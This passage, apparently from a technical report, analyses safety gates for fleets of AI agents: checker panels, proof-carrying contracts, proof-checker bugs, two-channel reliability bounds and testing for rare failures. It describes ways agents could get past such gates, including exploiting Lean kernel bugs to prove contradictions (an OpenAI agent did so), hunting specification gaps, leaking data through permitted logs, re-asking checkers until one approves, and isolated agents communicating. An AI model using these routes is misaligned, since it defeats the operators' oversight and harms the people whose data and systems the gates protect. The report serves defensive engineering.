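|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing required the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Code linking the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | The server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

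More than eight months of searching found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, whereas a one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems contained 12. The unverified systems are larger and heavily used, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the proofs do seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered. The bugs found in the verified systems were in interface code, which was typically only a few hundred lines long.

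Compilers show a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested 11 C compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Six of the CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not yet cover, and two came from a description of the processor that left out a size limit. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) says that errors in how languages are modelled or in the calls to outside algorithms could still produce wrong code. Even so, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), independent tests found CompCert's bug rate to be orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers. The nuclear platform uses CompCert without any of its unproved extensions.

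An operator can expect a proof requirement to work well on whatever it covers, and should look for the remaining danger in what it leaves out.

### Harm that the specification omits

Suppose the operator in the disk example writes the constraint "at least one copy of the customer records must exist". There are two copies, on disks A and B. An agent asks to erase disk A and correctly proves that one copy will remain. But the copy on disk B is encrypted and the only key is on disk A, so the deletion satisfies the constraint but leaves the records unreadable.

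A better constraint would require that someone has recently restored the records from another disk without using disk A. That would close this gap, though there may be others. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so an agent can satisfy every clause by booking a useless trip.

A proof checker cannot detect such omissions. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration that used the proof assistant Lean, notes that Lean offers no guarantee against false statements written by its users or by AI tools.

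The server in one system that Fonseca and colleagues studied carried out each request exactly once, but the specification did not require it to. The researchers disabled the protection against duplicates by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. In a payment system, the altered program could charge a customer twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the promised property differently. Someone relying on the proof could easily have assumed more protection than the developers intended.

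One remedy is to introduce errors deliberately and check whether verification catches them. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by making random changes to a program. Depending on the function, the tool needed an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts to find a version that passed verification without the protection against duplicates.

An operator can similarly test a contract by writing down the end state of each known incident or near miss and checking that the constraint forbids it. The state "one copy exists and no key exists" satisfies the first disk constraint, so this test would expose the gap before any agent did. People and language models searching for such states find only the harms they think of.

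Agents may also hit gaps in the specification more often than they would by chance, because they keep trying methods until a proof succeeds. If the gate rejects one way of freeing disk space, for example, the agent tries another. When every safe method is slow or hard to prove, the agent may end up using a dangerous one whose danger the specification omits.

### Wrong models of tools and the world

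A complete specification doesn't help if the gate's description of the world is wrong. In the stale inventory example, "the inventory listed this disk as unused on 1 March" stays true even if someone starts using the disk the next day. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly distinguish a record that a hotel once confirmed a booking from a claim that the booking still stands. A safe deletion requires the disk to be unused now, so a contract that accepts the old record instead lets the agent get approval to delete a disk that may be in use.

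Tools can also behave in ways that their models rule out. In one bug that Fonseca and colleagues found, a restarting server took any failure to open its backup to mean that no backup existed. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could make it respond as if earlier operations had never happened. If a tool that lists copies of the customer records had a similar fault, an agent could build a valid proof from the tool's wrong answer.

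The remedy is to test the tools against their models under bad conditions, with lost and repeated messages, full disks and crashes halfway through an operation. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit along these lines that detected 13 of their 16 bugs. Such tests can refute a model with a single result outside it, but they cannot show that the model is complete. If 10,000 independent test calls all stay within the model, the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the violation rate is still 0.037%. In the running case, that rate would mean violations in 369 of the fleet's million requests a year.

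Most such violations would be harmless, but the operator does not know which. In production, the gate should keep comparing results with the model, for instance by checking its payment ledger against the provider's statements. It should stop issuing approvals at the first mismatch. This limits repeated damage but cannot undo the first irreversible action.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

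Researchers disagree about how far formal guarantees can reach. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed a framework that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Ciliberto and colleagues present their contracts as a development of this approach for agents that act through tools. They argue that a contract requires a model of only the quantities in its clauses, not of the agent's reasoning, although that model must still cover outside changes.

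Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, warn that a mathematical guarantee may define safety too narrowly and so permit some catastrophes. They add that provably safe systems may perform too poorly for anyone to use them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that mathematics alone cannot settle coverage, the empirical assumption that the real system can do only what its model allows.

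How much a proof leaves unproved depends on how much of the world its model has to cover. For a spending limit, the model can consist of a ledger and a payment provider's promise to decline larger charges, and an operator can test both. A proof that deleting a disk is safe needs a model that also covers backups, keys and other teams' clean-up jobs, which is harder but still possible to write and test. A guarantee that no action will ever cause a catastrophe would need a model of customers, competitors and public institutions, and nobody knows how to write or test one.

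The studies of verified software support guarantees for narrow, well-instrumented operations but give little support for broad ones. Even verified programs that only had to keep copies of data consistent failed at their interfaces with ordinary networks and disks.

### Bugs in the proof checker and the code around it

Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, can have bugs. The most serious kind lets someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. An agent with such a proof could "prove" that 1,450 + 600 ≤ 2,000 and exceed the travel budget in the previous section's example.

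*The Equational Theories Project* describes such bugs as rare but not unknown. Several were found in 2026, some with the help of AI. According to Lean (2026), a release of 22 July fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* describes a later release that fixed three more soundness problems, which OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a contradiction in two different ways.

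The most instructive case for a gate is Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. According to Lean (2026), the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in the external checker.

A second proof checker adds less protection than multiplying the two checkers' failure probabilities suggests. Multiplying would be reasonable if proofs came from an honest prover, because a proof that triggered different bugs in both checkers by accident would be extraordinarily rare. But an agent that searches for flaws can put an exploit for each checker into the same proof. A second checker is still worthwhile because it takes few resources to run and forces an attacker to find two working exploits before the developers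 fix either bug.

Code outside the kernel can also report a false success. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in one of Lean's text-handling functions that made a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear checked, although the kernel's logic was sound. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older case in which a proof-search command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had properly checked. The build tool that Fonseca and colleagues tested read only the first message in the verifier's output, so it missed a second one reporting that the prover had stopped unexpectedly. It then declared any program correct, even one that asserted a falsehood.

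A submitted proof is also untrusted input, which an attacker can use to crash the checker. *Keel* (2026) reports tests of a proof checker for small programs that run inside an operating system's core. A malformed 180-byte proof could make that checker follow an invalid memory address. The software underneath a verified program can be vulnerable too. In a test reported by kirancodes.me (2026), a crafted 156-byte file given to a verified program for ZIP archives made Lean's runtime write past the end of its memory buffer. Every Lean program depends on that runtime, including any gate written in Lean.

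Several precautions follow from these cases:

- The gate should open only on an explicit success for the exact statement it asked the agent to prove. A crash, a timeout or an unfamiliar message should count as a refusal.
- The checker should run separately from any code that the agent supplies. The bug of 22 July required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's recommended tool for checking suspect proofs, comparator, was not affected.
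- The gate should accept only a fixed list of axioms and forbid shortcuts that trust more software. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns about a Lean command that trusts the entire compiler, where known bugs have led to proofs of contradictions.
- After every update, the operator should submit proofs of false statements and confirm that the gate refuses them.

### Actions that avoid the gate

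No checker, however reliable, can stop an action that never reaches it. An agent can bypass the checker through a forgotten password or an open network connection, but also through its own model. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that if an agent runs on an outside company's model, that company receives everything the agent sends to the model, even if every tool call has a valid proof. In the travel contract, the gate keeps the passport's contents from the agent, so they can't leak in this way.

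An agent can also disclose forbidden data through a tool it is allowed to use. Suppose it is allowed to write to a log that an outside monitoring firm reads. It could copy customer records into the log, and each call would satisfy a contract that restricts only emails and file transfers. To prevent this, the contract has to limit what the agent can read or what it can write to the log.

Ciliberto and colleagues recommend running the agent in a sandbox with no network route, except one to its model provider where the contract allows it. An operator should also test the sandbox, because the OpenAI agents that communicated in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated. A tester with the agent's access should try to reach the protected systems, the credentials and other agents without going through the gate. If any attempt succeeds, the guarantee no longer holds for actions that could take the same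 route.

### Judgements inside a proof

If a clause relies on an appointed language model's verdict, a proof can be valid even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose an agent may erase a disk once the model has recorded that the disk contains nothing of value. If the model errs as often as a checker in the running case, and all the dangerous requests are deletions of this kind, it wrongly clears five a year, and the agent can supply a valid proof for each. Requiring three such models to agree reduces this to 1.007 a year, the same as in an ordinary vote.

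The contract's keeping the first verdict, as the travel contract does with hotel ratings, is important because it stops an agent from asking again until a checker approves. If each attempt went to a fresh checker from the running case, an agent that asked 20 times would get at least one approval for 57% of dangerous requests. The agent must also be unable to get a new verdict by rewording the question. But keeping the first verdict makes a mistaken one permanent, so a contract needs a rule for reopening a verdict when new evidence appears.

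Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest fixing in advance what evidence the model receives and testing the model on borderline and misleading cases. Where possible, replacing the model's opinion with facts that a program can look up is safer. Examples are when the disk was last written to and the result of a restore test. If the model still has to make a judgement, the operator should measure the failures it shares with other checkers, as for any checker.

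### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Even if everything described so far goes right for every agent, the fleet could still cause a catastrophe, because each proof-carrying contract binds only one agent.

Suppose a hospital's booking service runs on 200 servers and fails if fewer than 150 are working. Each of 30 maintenance agents has a contract that lets it take at most two servers offline at a time. One night, they all take two offline. With 60 servers offline, only 140 are working, so the service fails even though each agent has a valid proof that it kept to its limit.

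The simplest remedy is to divide the spare capacity in advance. Fifty servers can safely be offline at once, which isn't enough for each of the 30 agents to take down two, so each may take down only one. At most 30 servers are then offline, and at least 170 are working. But maintenance can never use the remaining spare capacity of 20 servers, and an agent that needs to restart two servers together can't do its job even when all the other agents are idle.

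A shared ledger avoids this waste. If b servers are offline and an agent wants to take q more, it has to prove that

b + q ≤ 50

With many agents, timing becomes a problem. If 49 servers are offline, two agents can each read the ledger and correctly prove that 49 + 1 ≤ 50. If the gate executes both calls, 51 servers are offline.

Ciliberto and colleagues' gate prevents a similar error for a single agent by rejecting any proof based on information from before the last executed call. That rule would be safe but slow for a fleet. If 30 agents submitted proofs at once, the gate would execute one call, and the other 29 agents would have to prove their calls again. Completing all 30 calls could take 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 proofs.

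A reservation system is more practical. A small program hands out shares of the 50 servers one request at a time, and each agent proves that its call stays within its share. The shares can never total more than 50, whatever order the agents act in. Agents that reserve servers and don't use them will cause some false refusals, so reservations need a time limit. The program must also confirm that the servers are back online before it releases a reservation.

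These safeguards cover only quantities that somebody has thought to count. If a contract lets agents send a contractor ten customer records per request, 5,000 permitted requests would disclose up to 50,000 records. The operator should track fleet-wide totals over time for anything that can accumulate into a catastrophe, such as disclosed records, deleted copies and committed money.

### When one model writes the action, the specification and the review

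Writing specifications is laborious, so an operator may be tempted to have the same model that runs the agents write them. Doing so can remove most of the benefit of a proof.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs in verified systems to redundancy. A verified component can violate its proved properties only if its developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. As with two checkers, this redundancy works badly if the mistakes have a common cause instead of being independent.

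Suppose the same model serves as agent, specification writer and reviewer, and in all three roles it treats the inventory as always up to date. As the agent, it requests permission to erase a disk that the inventory lists as unused. As the specification writer, it drafts the rule that agents may erase only disks listed as unused, and as the reviewer, it approves that rule. The proof that the request satisfies the rule takes one line and is valid, so the gate executes the deletion. But the inventory is out of date, and the deletion destroys the customer records stored on the disk.

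If every dangerous request arose from a belief that had also shaped the specification, the gate would stop none of the 100 dangerous requests in the running case. It would still block harmless requests for which the agent found no proof, and the operator would still pay for the provers.

Real cases should be less extreme, but the problem might not show up in an ordinary quality score. Suppose a draft specification covers 90% of a general list of hazards. If its omissions were unrelated to the agents' mistakes, about 10 of the 100 dangerous requests would get through. If the omissions were mostly hazards that the model also overlooks when it acts, 50 might get through, even though the score would still be 90%.

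A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing. Fonseca and colleagues found a human-written test that was supposed to confirm that a photo had arrived whenever a post was marked "Uploaded", but it only checked that the post's own text was not empty, which is always true when the text reads "Uploaded". A model that only has to get its proofs accepted can succeed with a rule like this. To catch the worst cases, an operator can ask the prover to justify a plainly catastrophic call, such as erasing every disk, and treat the rule as worthless if the prover finds a valid proof.

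Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write a specification should write its tests. For a gate, those people should work from past incidents and the operator's list of unacceptable outcomes, without seeing the model's draft. Using a model from another company for the review probably helps too, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the first.

If many contracts reuse one module, a mistake that reviewers miss in it affects all of the contracts' agents at once. The operator should therefore record which contracts use each module, so that it can suspend all of those contracts as soon as someone finds a gap in the module.

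## Combining a voting panel with a proof check

A voting panel lets through dangerous requests that mislead every checker, and a proof check lets through harms that its specification omits. An operator can run both and execute a request only if both approve it. Earlier sections gave many reasons not to multiply the failure rates of two checkers, but in a special case their product is a safe upper limit on the combined failure rate.

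### Two ways to shut down a reactor

The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the system was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that its designers might have claimed it had no design faults.

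Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how to combine these two kinds of claim. Channel A is complex and fails on a share pA of demands. Channel B is simple and possibly perfect, which means that it may never fail on any demand, however long it runs. The probability that B is imperfect is pB. If either channel can make the system safe, then

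P(both fail on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

The proof is short. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. This gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB

B's imperfection stays the same on every demand, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on the next one. The first factor on the right is therefore pA.

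Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, compare this to drawing a ball from each of two urns. One urn holds every demand the system might face, and the demands on which A fails are black. The other holds every program that comparable teams might have built for B by the same methods, and the imperfect ones are black. Neither draw affects the other.

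The argument fails if B is merely reliable, as a second panel would be. B then fails on particular requests, and A is more likely to fail on those requests too. The joint failure rate is the product of the two failure rates plus a covariance that operators rarely know.

### Both checks in the running case

For a gate, a demand is a dangerous request, A is the panel, B is the proof check, and refusing the request is the safe outcome. In the running example, three checkers that must all approve let through 1.007 of the 100 dangerous requests a year. If the proof check is imperfect with probability 0.1, adding it reduces that number to at most 0.10 a year.

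Perfection requires more than a valid proof. Littlewood and Rushby count every critical failure against B, including those caused by a wrong specification. If the specification omits some dangerous requests, B is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is no better than the panel's own failure rate. The operator can still apply the theorem to the requests that the specification covers and count the rest separately.

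Suppose the specification omits 20 of the 100 dangerous requests, and the panel catches the same share of those as of the others. Only the panel can stop those 20, and about 0.20 a year get through. Of the other 80, at most 0.08 a year get through both checks. The total is at most about 0.28 a year, most of it from the omitted requests.

| Gate | False approvals a year |
|---|---|
| Panel of three, all of which must approve | 1.007 |
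| The panel and a proof check that is imperfect with probability 0.1 | at most 0.10 |
| The same, if the specification omits 20% of dangerous requests | about 0.28 |
| The same, if all the panel's shared failures fall among the omitted requests | about 1.00 |

An operator with the 0.28 gate gains more from improving the specification than from improving the proof checker. Halving the specification gap lowers the 0.28 to 0.19, while halving the probability that the check is imperfect lowers it only to 0.24.

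The last row applies if, for example, the people who wrote the specification trusted the stale inventory as much as the checkers do. The proof check then stops almost none of the dangerous requests that the panel misses, even though it covers 80% of dangerous requests overall.

The figure of 0.10 a year is an average over two cases, not a steady rate of one catastrophe every ten years. There is a 90% chance that the proof check, B, is perfect and no covered request ever gets through. There is a 10% chance that it is flawed, in which case the operator has, at worst, about one catastrophe a year until someone repairs it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%. It would be 63% for a gate with the same average but an independent risk on each request.

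The first failure therefore shows that the proof check is flawed, and until someone fixes it, the operator should base the estimate on the panel alone.

### Uncertainty about the two numbers

So far we have treated pA and pB as known. In practice an operator has to estimate them, and the two estimates are dependent. For example, if the panel does badly in a test because its instructions misdescribe what counts as a backup, the operator should also doubt the specification, which may contain the same misunderstanding.

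For example, an operator might think its engineers were equally likely to have understood the task well, in which case pA = 0.2% and pB = 0.02, or badly, in which case pA = 1.8% and pB = 0.18. Multiplying the average pA (1%) by the average pB (0.1) gives 0.1%. The actual risk is the average of the two products, 0.164%, so multiplying the averages understates it by more than a third.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all such doubts into one number, C, the probability of a fault in something that both channels share. They assume that both channels are certain to fail if there is such a fault. The bound becomes

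P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates, assuming no shared fault. For a well-built system they suggest C = 1 in 100,000, PA = 1 in 1,000 and PB = 1 in 100. The result is 2 in 100,000, and half of that is C. Better channels would barely help, because even if PA × PB fell to zero the bound would still be 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends not claiming a lower probability than that for common-cause faults.

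C has to be small for the combination to be worth much. With a C of 0.1%, the bound for the running case is about 0.20 false approvals a year. With a C of 1%, it is 1.10, which is higher than the figure for the panel alone. The operator can then no longer claim any benefit from the proof check, though a bound that high doesn't mean the check does harm.

An assessor may also find it hard to estimate C, but *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) requires only separate beliefs about each channel. It shows that an assessor can multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. If an operator is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, it can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

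However, the remaining doubt greatly affects the average risk. In another example, an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100. The average failure probability could still be about 5%, because the two doubts might coincide and both channels might then be useless. If the assessor can also rule out a pA above 1 in 1,000 and a pB above 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 1 in 100,000. An operator therefore gains a lot from evidence that excludes very bad values, even if that evidence does little to narrow down the likely ones.

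### Proof checks that are nearly perfect

No amount of testing can distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a trillion cases. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with near-perfection, which means that B fails on at most a tiny share ε of demands. If pB is now the probability that B is not even nearly perfect, the bound is

P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term covers the case where B is nearly perfect, because the two channels can't fail together more often than B fails. The second term covers every other case, by the same argument as before.

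The operator chooses ε so that a nearly perfect B would probably never fail during its working life. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a reactor faces two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε has to be about 1 in 10,000. A fleet with 100 dangerous requests a year would face 1,000 in ten years, so for the same chance ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. An ε that small adds less than 0.001 false approvals a year to the 0.10 in the running case.

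In return, the operator can make much better use of successful tests. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with numbers loosely based on Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. After ten million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the pair's failure rate was about 1 in a million, compared with 76 in a million if B had to be strictly perfect. After 100,000 tests, the two limits were almost the same, at 74 and 76 in a million. An operator could run ten million tests on a proof checker, because a program can generate invalid proofs, but not on the specification, because testing it requires realistic dangerous requests.

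Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found a problem with using these models to learn from experience. They assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so a single request on which A fails and B works would prove B perfect. In the running case, the panel approves about one dangerous request a year. The first time the proof check caught one, it would seem perfect, even though a flawed check could easily catch that request and miss the next.

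The assumption is safe for setting a limit in advance, but not for updating that limit after one channel has failed. Popov also shows that recording only whether the whole system failed can make the system look safer than recording each channel separately would. A gate should therefore log the panel's verdict and the proof check's verdict separately, even when one refusal has already blocked the request.

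### False alarms

Adding a second check that can block requests also adds a second way for harmless requests to be blocked. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this problem for reactors, where an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and sometimes dangerous. The false alarm rates of A and B add up, whereas their probabilities of missing a demand multiply. In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, B may also be perfect at avoiding false alarms, so it may add few of them.

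A proof requirement doesn't have that advantage, because even a faultless one blocks harmless requests that arrive without a proof. Suppose agents fail to prove 6% of harmless requests, independently of how the panel votes. The combined gate then refuses about 115,000 harmless requests a year, compared with 58,800 for the panel alone.

The operator can recover much of this by requiring only two of the three approvals. Combined with the proof check, the gate then refuses about 61,000 harmless requests and lets through at most 0.15 dangerous ones. Requiring all three approvals would lower that limit to 0.10 but add 54,000 refusals. Based on these upper limits, unanimity is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least as bad as about 1.2 million refusals, compared with 124,000 without the proof check. A good proof check therefore weakens the case for requiring unanimity, except for requests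 outside the specification, where the comparison without the proof check still applies.

### Monitors on aircraft

An aircraft in flight can't simply shut down. Littlewood and Rushby extend their theorem to monitored systems, in which a complex channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if it detects unsafe behaviour. If the working channel fails at rate fA and the monitor is imperfect with probability pB, then undetected failures occur at a rate of at most

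M + fA × pB

M is the failure rate of mechanisms that both use, such as sensors. A 1 in 1,000 probability of imperfection already makes a large difference here. Limiting false alarms can require a much stronger claim, perhaps 1 in a million, because the monitor alone causes them. The claim can be weaker if false alarms do little harm or if tests show that they are rare.

Two incidents show that a monitor's usefulness depends on what it measures. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one in better working order was supposed to control the pumps, but the one the system selected could not send its commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed.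 The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked whether the fuel was properly distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. They recommend taking the conditions a monitor checks from the system's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe, instead of from the requirements for its components. For a deletion, the equivalent monitor would check that someone can still restore the customer records, not only that the agent followed the deletion procedure.

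The monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997 had the opposite problem. It treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

An automatic stop can cause similar trouble. Suppose a monitor suspends all maintenance agents at the hospital whenever too many servers are offline. If the agents are restarting servers after a power cut, the stop prolongs the outage it was meant to limit. For long operations, the operator has to define a safe way to pause before it can assume that refusing an action is harmless.

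### When a gate for AI agents meets the conditions

The theorem requires B to be simple enough that a claim of perfection is believable. A small proof checker with a narrow contract, such as a spending limit, may qualify. A language model is not simple enough, however accurate it is, so the theorem's product never applies to two panels of language models.

Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified channels. The 0.1 in the running case is more cautious, but it is still an assumption about the whole channel, including the tool models and the code that passes requests to the checker. Littlewood and Rushby say that if an assessor finds a fault during final testing, the claim no longer holds and the developers must replace the channel. An operator that often changes its contracts and tools creates a new B each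 time and has to justify the claim again.

The theorem also assumes that demands arrive independently of B's flaws. Unlike a reactor, an agent may search for faults in its protection system, as the OpenAI agent that exploited a bug in Lean's proof checker did. If agents discover the flaw whenever the proof check is flawed, and then submit ten times as many dangerous requests, about ten a year get past the panel in those cases. The average over all cases returns to 1.007, so the second check no longer provides a benefit, even if the panel is no worse at judging each request.

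This is one reason to be careful with comparisons to nuclear safety. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls defence in depth, or stacking several layers of protection, a useful example from nuclear power, but notes that AI can fail in much more varied ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers defence in depth unlikely to be enough alone, because the approach focuses on accidents and malfunctions. A gate can reduce the problem by limiting repeated attempts and suspending an agent that submits malformed proofs. The panel should also vote without knowing whether the proof was valid, because members who know it passed may trust that check and approve more readily.

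### Safety techniques that fail together

The same question arises for the methods developers use to make models safe. Dung and Mai compared seven of these methods across seven conditions that might make them fail.

Three easy-to-use techniques share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. All three could fail if a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing one. Combining them may therefore add little protection over using just one.

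Dung and Mai find that debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal signals that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Debate may expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering does not rely on two models not colluding. But their table lists both as vulnerable to models that generalise from their training in dangerous ways.

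They describe the analysis as exploratory. It records whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how often it would, so nobody can calculate a co-failure rate from it. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished model. Still, the comparison supports pairing a panel with something other than more models, because checkers from different companies may have had similar safety training, while a proof check does not rely on any model's training having worked.

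### Limits, reversible actions and human approval

If an operator can't write a good specification, the simplest alternative for the second layer is an execution limit, such as a program that lets the fleet erase no more than one disk a day. A program this small could plausibly enforce its limit perfectly. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) rates such controls as strong protection against actions that exceed the limit, provided every action passes through them, but not against abuse within the limit. The fleet could still destroy the customer records if the first disk it erased held the only copy.

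Making actions reversible deals with that first mistake. The gate could disconnect a disk and wait 30 days before erasing it. Somebody who needs the missing records will probably complain, which gives the operator evidence that the checkers didn't have. If half of the dangerous requests that pass the panel are reversible and the operator notices nine in ten of those in time, catastrophes fall from 1.007 to about 0.55 a year. Nothing similar works for leaked data, because the operator can't take it back.

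Reversibility also makes a proof requirement easier to meet. Proving that nobody will ever need a disk is practically impossible, but an agent may be able to prove that the disk will remain intact and reconnectable for 30 days. The specification then needs to cover only the storage system, and only until the disk is finally erased. The erasure can go through a separate check.

Human approval adds less protection than it appears to. In Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. At that rate, a person who reviewed everything the panel approved would have to read 941,000 requests a year, and would reduce false approvals only from 1.007 to 0.87 a year. The theorem does not apply to human reviewers because they can err on any request, and they may rely on the same stale inventory as the panel. Human review is more useful on a short list. If 1% of approved requests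 are irreversible, a reviewer would see about 26 a day, few enough to call the owner of a disk instead of reading the checkers' summary.

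## Testing a gate against rare failures and counting its cost

The three-checker unanimous gate in the running case lets through about one dangerous request a year. If these requests arrive at random, the gate has a 37% chance of going a year without a catastrophe and a 78% chance of going three months without one. A gate ten times safer would have a 90% chance of going a year without one. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the operator has the safer gate, because it is only about two and a half times as likely with that gate.

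Some catastrophes, such as a leak of customer records, can also stay hidden for years. Medicine has the same difficulty with side effects. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a failure has probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke, set this chance to 0.05:

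(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing that clean record. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule of three to surgeons and takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The Clopper–Pearson interval has a higher upper end, about 3.7/n, because it divides the 5% between its two ends.

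After a million requests without a catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as 3 per million by the rule of three, which in the running case is three catastrophes a year. Counting only the 100 dangerous requests among them gives the same result, because up to 3% of those could be getting through.

When the rule is applied to years of operation, the upper bound on the yearly rate is 3 divided by the number of years without a catastrophe. Showing that a gate allows fewer than 0.1 catastrophes a year therefore takes about 30 years without one, and no fleet will keep the same models that long.

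To avoid the wait, the operator can run a seeded test, which sends known dangerous requests to the gate with execution disabled and counts how many pass. If there are 100 dangerous requests a year, 0.1 catastrophes a year means that 0.1% of them pass. To demonstrate a lower rate, the gate must block about 3,000 seeded requests (3/0.001) without a miss. The seeded requests must resemble the real dangerous ones and be independent of one another.

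If the gate passes one dangerous request, the operator needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim, and if it passes two, about 6,300. A gate must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of finishing the tests without a miss. One that passes 0.05% of dangerous requests has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a miss. Exposing a bad gate takes far fewer tests. The three-checker gate passes 1.007% of dangerous requests, so 300 tests have a 95% chance of revealing at least one miss.

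Mistaking the upper limit for the most likely miss rate can lead to a bad choice. Suppose gate A has passed 300 tests without a miss, while gate B has missed 15 in 3,000. The upper limits are 1% for A and about 0.8% for B. An operator comparing these limits would choose B, which is known to miss about 0.5%, even though A's expected rate is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such conservative limits can backfire in later decisions, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. Assuming no prior knowledge doesn't give a single answer, because there are several ways to express that assumption. Two common ones put A's expected rate at 0.33% and 0.17%.

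### How far testing can go

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A program at that limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

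Engineers can't safely use voting to get round this problem by measuring each program's failure rate separately and multiplying, because the programs may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, but joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the programs were independent would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, more than 300 times too low. No feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates, although experiments can disprove it.

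Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the one-in-a-billion target. They calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A gate partly fits this description. In the running case, it receives a dangerous request about twice a week, but a tester can send it 3,000 in 50 hours, at one minute each.

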